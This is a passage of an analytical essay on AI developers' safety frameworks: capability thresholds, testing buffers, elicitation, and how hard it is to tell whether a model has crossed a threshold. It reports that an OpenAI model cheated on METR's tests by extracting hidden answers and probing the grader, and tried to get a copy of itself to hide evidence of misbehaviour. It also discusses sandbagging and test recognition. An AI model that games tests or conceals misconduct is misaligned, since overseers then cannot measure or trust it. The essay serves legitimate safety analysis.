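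The steering wheel and pedals are a harder case, because they also let a person take over when the software fails, which nobody inside a Zoox or a Cybercab can do. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the federal standards did not test how well the software drove, and an exemption from equipment standards leaves that gap open. A regulator can confirm that a car without mirrors is as good as one with them and still not know whether it will brake for a pedestrian. The NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require a safety assessment from every developer and evaluate it, which would have addressed the gap more directly.

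Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, instead of relying on an exemption. It began public rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA immediately opened an audit of about 1,000 of the vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agency is examining whether Tesla assumed that certain standards did not apply to the Cybercab. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, the Cybercab will need no exemption and so will face no cap on numbers. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said that the agency supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed the law.

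### What companies must report

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The agency loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor crashes of self-driving cars that cause less than $1,000 of property damage, or crashes involving driver-assistance systems that only require a tow truck.

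NHTSA and the industry argued that the old rules produced duplicate reports and paperwork about trivial events. The Tesla data partly support this, since a collision at 1 mph seldom reveals much about the risk of a fatal one. A five-day deadline may also produce more accurate first reports.

But serious crashes are so rare that minor ones provide most of the early evidence. Two of the five crashes under remote control happened at about 1 mph or less and damaged only property, yet outsiders learned from reports like these that remote operators were driving Tesla's cars. Raising the reporting threshold also makes crash counts from before and after the change harder to compare, because the count can fall even if the fleet has as many crashes as before.

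The reports also lack important details. AutoGuide found four crashes in September 2026 involving Cybercab test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. Two caused injuries, and a third was a highway collision at 53 mph. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of all four as confidential business information, so the public filings do not show what the cars did or who was at fault.

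## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: testing early enough to catch a threshold

Robotaxi companies can learn from minor crashes before a serious one happens. Companies that build the most advanced AI models get fewer small warnings about the dangers they consider most serious, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They therefore test whether a model could give such help, and plan stronger safeguards for when it can. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for those safeguards, and a frontier safety framework is the published policy that links the two.

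Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set a numerical safety margin in the framework it adopted in September 2023. Thirteen months later it dropped the number, saying that nobody could yet predict the right size with confidence. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, also keeps a "safety buffer", but its current framework doesn't specify the size.

### Why the tests need a buffer

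A model becomes more capable during training, and thorough tests are slow, partly because staff may have to train the model further to find out what it can do. If developers test only occasionally, a model may be well below the threshold at one test and past it at the next. Its abilities can also keep growing after training, as people find better prompts or connect it to new tools.

Tests can also miss abilities a model already has. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on questions about pathogens even if it could answer them correctly, and someone who stole the model could train the refusals away. Testers therefore try to bring out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation, and if they do this poorly, the model looks safer than it is.

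The buffer has to cover both the abilities a model gains between tests and the abilities that the tests miss. A developer can reduce the first by testing more often and the second by testing more carefully, but the same staff have to do both.

### The 2023 rule

Anthropic (2023) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 would apply to a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

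Anthropic measured a model's progress in effective compute, roughly the computation that training would have taken without better methods. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including mid-training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to "trigger at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about", and aimed for a buffer of 6x effective compute. Because the buffer was larger than the 4x interval, training could continue while staff ran the tests.

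Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The test should then trigger at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test is due at 396. That test triggers, and the model can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 before it reaches 600.

If a test triggered and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior managers would consider deleting them.

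Anthropic could also conclude that the test had been too cautious and write a new one. But it had to pause training first, then confirm that the model was not close to the next level and update the published policy before resuming.

### How long a buffer of 6x lasts

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor of *k* is:

*t* = 12 × ln *k* / ln *g*

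At growth of 10x a year, a 6x increase takes about 9.3 months and a 4x increase takes about 7.2 months. If a model barely passes one test, Anthropic would have about two months between the next 4x test and the threshold. In that time, staff would have to finish the test, interpret it and either strengthen safeguards or stop training.

The growth rate is an assumption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses 9x a year as an illustration, multiplying a threefold increase in computation by a threefold improvement in methods. If AI doubled the rate of progress, two years of growth would fit into one, making the figure 81x a year. The last row below is a hypothetical extreme.

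| Growth per year | Months to grow 4x | Months to grow 6x | Months left after a 4x test | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 1.7x | 3x |
| 10x | 7.2 | 9.3 | 2.1 | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 81x | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 3x | 9x |
| 1,000x | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 5.6x | 32x |

Doubling the rate of progress halves the time left, although the buffer is still 6x on paper.

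The three-month rule gave more protection than the two-month figure suggests. At growth of 10x a year, a model that barely passed a test would grow by a factor of 1.8 before the next one, leaving it about 6.3 months from the threshold. The 4x rule would trigger a test before the three-month rule only if growth exceeded 256x a year.

Growth can be that fast within a single training run because the compute count for a new model starts at zero. For example, a 100-day run might end at ten times the effective compute of the previous model, which had only just passed its test. If effective compute builds up at a steady rate, the new model reaches 4x on day 40 and the threshold, at 6x, on day 60. Staff would have 20 days between the two, but Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full round of tests, so the model could cross the threshold during training before the results were complete.

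All these figures hold only if the tests bring out everything the model can do. If better prompts and tools would improve the model as much as a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, the two-month margin after a 4x test would disappear.

### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2024

When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and publicly reported four shortcomings, which are still listed on the updates page of Anthropic (2026). It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

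Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Effective compute that grows 10x a year increases by about 2% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation. It had also replaced the example tasks in its autonomy test without updating its policy, which was ambiguous about whether the change required an update.

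In some tests, testers had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. But an ordinary user could apply these techniques, and the buffer was supposed to leave room for less obvious improvements.

The last shortcoming was that, in one domain Anthropic did not name, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a 6x buffer. They had relied on observations and rough predictions because their techniques could not predict the size of a buffer with confidence.

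Nobody can locate a point 6x before a threshold without knowing where the threshold is. Testers can measure how scores rise from smaller models to larger ones and extend the trend to estimate the threshold. But they can't check that estimate against a model that has the dangerous ability until someone trains one. The owner of the hook in the first section could load some hooks until they broke to find out how much they hold.

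Anthropic argued that rough predictions were good enough for now because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, though it said it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A buffer based on a smooth trend would fail if abilities jumped suddenly.

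### From three months to six

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the 4x interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six. The company said the shorter deadline had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

This is a plausible reason, since two careful tests a year may reveal more than four hurried ones. But the longer interval also gives a model more time to grow between tests. With a 6x buffer and growth of 10x a year, a model that had only just passed one test would be about 3.3 months from the threshold at the next, compared with 6.3 months under the old interval. To compensate, better elicitation would have to reveal hidden ability worth at least a 1.8-fold increase in effective compute. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that it had no metric for the effect of elicitation techniques, so nobody could tell whether the longer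 interval was worthwhile. By contrast, the NRC required owners of nuclear plants to show that their meters were more accurate before it let them use part of the 2% margin.

The new policy also replaced the buffer with a written argument. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and informally forecast how it would perform by the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

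In one respect this was more cautious than the old rule. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough from a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stronger safeguards.

Outside critics objected that Anthropic had replaced definite commitments with general descriptions and was asking the public to trust its judgement. They had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience. Some also noted that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether new tests were due, without saying how often.

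The old numbers were less definite than they looked, since staff could not reliably establish the 6x buffer. They were still useful because they committed Anthropic to something specific, so it had to report a shortfall when it missed the commitment. An equally rough prediction would comply with the new policy, which asks only for informal estimates.

### What remains in the current version

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer contains a numerical buffer or an interval measured in effective compute. The February 2026 rewrite removed both the 4x rule and the general commitment to pause.

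Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with information no more than 30 days old at publication. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These are deadlines for publishing an analysis and don't specify how often staff must test a model in training. The policy gives no figure for "significantly".

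Effective compute triples in six months if it grows at 9x a year, but at 81x a year it grows ninefold in that time, which exceeds the old buffer. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due to AI doing research. The fixed reporting interval is therefore least adequate near that threshold, and the company would depend on its staff noticing in time that an extra analysis was due.

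Anthropic did create some safety margin in another way. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Its policy at the time required it to analyse the danger of misaligned models only after a model crossed the threshold. But when it launched the previous model, it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. Because it applied this similar duty early, it did not have to rely on measuring the threshold precisely.

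Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November 2026, to meet a higher safety standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company is also pausing the general release of new advanced models. The postponement gives staff more time to prepare safeguards but does not make the tests trigger any earlier.

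### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is built mainly around critical capability levels. These are the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Before each critical level, the company sets an alert threshold meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The alert may depend on test results, expert judgement or other information. It serves the same purpose as the early trigger in Anthropic's 2023 policy, so the different name does not add any margin.

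Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It also assesses a later version if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for considering it safe. The framework sets no fixed interval between tests, so the alert threshold has to cover an interval that depends on the pace of development and the release schedule. The company says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

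It may also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they find the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, the response may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate".

There can be good reasons to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, because the test may turn out to be too easy. But doing so resembles the decision at NASA's Marshall center to accept eroded O-rings once erosion had occurred. Whether the margin shrinks depends on what staff learned between the warning and the change. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the same kind of correction, but only after the company paused training and published the change. Google DeepMind's framework requires neither for a new alert threshold.

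### Tracked Capability Levels and stronger security

The April 2026 version added some margin by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to significant risks that may arise before a model reaches a critical level. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm. Google DeepMind must then assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, and may release the model only if it finds that risk acceptable.

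The other level concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. It applies when the company cannot rule out that the model, without additional safeguards, would significantly undermine human control. Staff must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including in high-risk uses inside the company. If they find the risk from internal use unacceptable, they must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

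A tracked level, unlike an alert threshold, brings its own duties before a model reaches the critical level. These duties are lighter because only a critical level requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have no tracked level yet.

The same version recommends Security Level 2+ for models that reach a critical level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level starts from the second level of RAND's scale for protecting model weights and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The added measures may include background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team. This makes a model harder to steal but does not give earlier warning that it has become dangerous.

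Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level of security for a model if that level matches what other developers apply to similar models. When deciding whether to release a model, it may consider that a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, since its own model would then add little risk. That reasoning may be correct for a single release, but if several companies adopt it, each can use the others' weak safeguards to justify its own. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic ruled out this comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom" and assessed its models as if no other advanced AI systems existed.

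An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the tracked levels and the higher security standard to be improvements, but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This matters most for the buffer, because the company's own staff set the alert threshold, decide how far a model is from the critical level and can then move the alert. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but that would not cover a change to an alert threshold.

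## Why it is hard to say whether an AI model has crossed a threshold

An early warning works only if staff can tell how far a model is from the dangerous ability. Three measurements published in 2026 left that distance unclear. After a laboratory trial, researchers still could not tell how much AI helps novices produce a virus. Testers of an OpenAI model got estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20. Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for its newest model, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

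### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is set at a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate its model's total before training starts, from the chips it will use and the hours they will run, and outsiders can estimate it. But the total does not measure what the model can do, which also depends on its data, training methods and tools.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploiting them. Testers can check for this by giving the model tasks. But the results are only a limited guide to how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what else they need and whether safeguards stop them.

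A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually by setting a maximum probability for harm of a given severity. For example, a developer might promise that the chance of its model contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people will stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. This kind of threshold is the closest to what the public cares about and the hardest to check. Confirming the figure from experience alone would take about 30,000 years without such an attack, according to the formula for failure-free tests of self-driving cars. Analysts would have to combine estimates of other quantities, such as the number of likely attackers and the share who fail for lack of knowledge.

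Most developers use capability thresholds as a substitute for risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of several companies. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others define theirs by a model's abilities. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. But Meta does not assign probabilities to these outcomes, so they do not set a limit on risk either.

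### What "significantly help" leaves open

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The phrase appeared in an earlier version, which ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, and the February 2026 rewrite kept it.

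Testers have to decide what counts as help. A model might enable more people to finish the work, or only let them finish sooner or get further before they fail. The apparent size of the effect also depends on how testers express it. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The chance has tripled, but 998 novices in 1,000 would have had the same result without the model. If ten people try, the model adds 0.02 expected successes, and if 5,000 people try, it adds ten. The word "significantly" does not specify which of these figures matters.

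Testers also need something to compare the model with. For its separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's cyber threshold instead depends on what a model adds to other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. When the baseline moves like this, each new model may add only a little to the one before, even if ten of them together make attacks much easier.

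A few thresholds contain numbers. According to Jackson and colleagues, the developer Magic set one at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. Outsiders could use that number to show that Magic was wrong about a model, which would be harder with Microsoft's threshold of "meaningful uplift". But they would first have to know what such an attack costs without the model, which is hard to find out because criminals do not publish what they spend.

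Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. This approach is defensible because a precise test can become obsolete within months. But a company that chooses its test after seeing the model can choose one that produces a convenient result.

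### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure how much an AI model helps people is to give it to some and withhold it from others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety filters switched off to learn what the models could contribute without them.

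Together, the tasks imitated producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received no instruction, only a goal for each task and an inventory that included materials they did not need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

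Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got at least that far. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

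If 20 in 100 novices complete a task without AI, a factor of 0.74 would mean that about 15 complete it with AI, a factor of 1.42 would mean 28, and a factor of 2.62 would mean 52. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to help that more than doubles the success rate. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%, but applying a policy that refers to significant help requires knowing how large the benefit is. The word "significant" can also mislead, because statisticians use it for a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, and a trial can fail to detect one simply because it is too small.

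This trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance would have required a little over 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

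The trial also can't show the most that AI could help an attacker. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilful users might have gained more. But participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The upper limit of 2.62 also does not apply to models released since.

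### One model, three time horizons

Tests without human participants are quicker, but they can also produce a wide range of results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test has more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

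GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would grade the final one. METR's estimate of the model's capabilities depended on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
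|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

At 40 hours a week, these estimates range from less than two days of work to nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years.

None of the three ways to score an attempt in which a model cheated is clearly right. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a flaw in a test also takes skill. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. For comparison, METR had estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,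 at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

METR did not consider any of the new figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. That conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores. The trend is also weakest as evidence when a model departs from it, which is one of the things a threshold test should detect.

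OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which would put the model over Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic found the answer unclear, even though it had more access to its own model than METR had to OpenAI's.

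Anthropic had built automated tests that could rule out a model's ability to replace a researcher but could not confirm it. A model that fails at tasks lasting a few hours can't replace a researcher, but one that succeeds may still be unable to manage a project lasting weeks. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model reached the pass mark on most of the tests. These tests were now saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum, or so far above the pass mark, that they no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a merely capable one.

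Opus 4.6 also solved nearly 100% of the problems in Cybench, a standard set of cybersecurity tests, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic saw signs of abilities it had expected only in later models. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the result did not require the company to do anything new. Anthropic said it was prioritizing harder tests and better monitoring for misuse.

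One of the research tests also showed how much a score depends on elicitation. The task was to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips. With an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), Opus 4.6 made the program 427 times faster. Anthropic's mark was 300 times, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. With the standard scaffold, the same model's speedup was less than half as large, well below the mark. There may be still better scaffolds that nobody has tried.

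Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey that asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Initially, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. In its final assessment, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this. People may well change their minds after thinking about what such a question means, but the result then depends on how the company follows up on the five dissenting answers.

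The employees knew the work better than any outsider, and they gave specific reasons: the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and to understand the organisation's priorities. But they had an interest in the company's success, and they disagreed about what they had observed, with estimates of their own productivity gains from the model ranging from 30% to 700%.

Anthropic called its conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model and wrote that "the margin to the threshold is unclear". It admitted that this kind of assessment was "more subjective than we would like".

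The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for an ability, the company should either presume the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic can answer that it never meant success on short tasks to count as proof of the ability. That is a fair answer about this model, but it means the company had no test that could have shown that a model had crossed the threshold.

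Anthropic also changed a warning threshold for biology. In one trial, experts used the model to write instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulties people would meet in a real laboratory. A model now has to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. The change made no difference this time, because the group that used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both thresholds. But the previous model's group had averaged 5.6, not far above the old one.

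The testers were also short of time, and they used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the testing software and analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with hidden aims could use this to distort the measurement of its abilities. It considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of such aims. That finding came partly from Anthropic's own tests, so it was not fully independent of the problem.

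### Models that recognise a test

AI models can learn to recognise tests because test questions often look artificial. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

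Anthropic looked for the first effect in Opus 4.6. Its researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that accompany the thought that it may be in a test. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, while most other results changed little. In the passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may use suspicion of a test to help it spot malicious requests, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real ones. If the second explanation is right, the experiment removed a safeguard the model normally has.

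METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones too. If a future model was seen to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection rather than become safer. METR thought that outsiders could not tell which had happened by testing a model before its release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

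### Treating a model as over the line

If nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can act as though it has. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 was one such precaution and put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". The company had earlier applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a similar precaution against biological weapons.

If a developer must apply safeguards unless it can show that they are unnecessary, doubt counts in favour of caution. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof on the eve of the Challenger launch. The requirement also reduces the incentive to test badly, because it gives the developer a reason to look for convincing evidence.

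The burden of the precaution depends on the duties that come with the threshold. For the research threshold, Anthropic's policy at the time required level 3 security, which was already in place, and the analysis of sabotage, so the extra work was mainly the staff time needed to write the report. Level 3 safeguards against biological weapons affect customers more, because the filters that block dangerous requests can also block a legitimate biologist. Anthropic exempts trusted users from the filters, but it first has to decide which users to trust.

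The next research threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It called for at least level 4 security, which is strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Putting that security in place before it was needed would have been far more expensive than writing a report. A developer is therefore most likely to take the least expensive precautions.

In principle, a precaution is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the model is over the line, multiplied by the harm *L* that the safeguards would then prevent, is greater than their cost *C*. That gives:

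*p* > *C* / *L*

If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm from a model that has crossed the threshold, they are worthwhile whenever the probability that it has crossed is above 1%. With rough figures for the cost, the harm prevented and the probability, a developer can make this decision without knowing whether the model has crossed the threshold, but few developers publish any of these figures.

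### Proposals for putting numbers on risk

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to state the maximum risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Each developer would then choose measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous and pair each one with a measurable standard for safeguards. If a model reached a certain score in a virology test, for example, its filters might have to stop 99% of experienced attackers. The developer would have to explain why this combination keeps the risk below the stated maximum, and would pause if it could not meet the standard.

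Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. An analyst draws a diagram of the factors that affect the risk, such as a model's abilities, the attackers' resources and the strength of the defences, and assigns probabilities to the links between them. New evidence about one factor then changes the estimates for the others. The evidence can come from tests or from real incidents, such as a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month.

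A network with only two factors is enough to show how this would treat a weak test. Suppose that analysts see a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. Their test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.053

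If the test does not detect the ability, the probability that the model has it falls from 20% to about 5%. But if poor elicitation means that the test detects the ability only 40% of the time, the probability falls to about 14% instead. To do this calculation, analysts must write down how good they think their elicitation is, and others can then challenge the figure.

The people who build a Bayesian network have to choose a figure for each input, and where no data exist, they have to guess. A precise result can hide how much of it is guesswork. NASA's managers had a figure for the risk of losing a shuttle, but it was about a thousand times lower than the engineers' estimate. A Bayesian network would be more useful if its builders published a range for each input and showed which guesses affect the result most.

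Developers could get such inputs by surveying experts, but expert forecasts for the biology trial were inaccurate. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. The trial was too small to rule out the predicted doubling, but the forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. The experts overestimated the risk in this case, but they could underestimate it for a newer model or a different task.

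### The comparison with older industries

No AI developer has a target comparable to the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

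They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They argue that this would be easier to notice if companies stated a maximum level of risk as a number, because a change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is more obvious than a new interpretation of "acceptable".

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and the criteria follow a risk management scheme that one of the authors helped develop. A low score also partly reflects how new the field is. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject explains only part of the gap.

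The developers' main defence is that they have no failure rates to work with. Aircraft engineers can test a sensor for thousands of hours to learn how often it fails, and their industry improved its rules after each accident. Nobody has comparable records for AI models that help with a biological attack. Stelling and colleagues accept that the difference is real, and add that some harms could be too large or irreversible to learn from gradually.

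The lack of accidents to learn from is a good reason to doubt any claim that a model has met a numerical target. It is a weaker reason for having no target, because a company can choose how much risk to accept before it has the data to show that it has kept to that level. The lack of accidents also makes it more important to decide in advance.

A number that nobody can verify could do harm if regulators or customers took it as proof. Boeing met its numerical limit for MCAS partly by multiplying in a 1 in 1,000 chance that reviewers later rejected. Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid precise promises. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A violation is easier to prove when a company has committed to a figure than when it has promised to keep risk acceptable.

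## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety commitments revised in a competitive market

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so they can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Later that year, both companies still held back training and releases, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

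### One clause in three versions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, let the company lower a model's safety level if defences against attacks improved or if dangerous information became widely available anyway, but not because rivals had released equally dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities.

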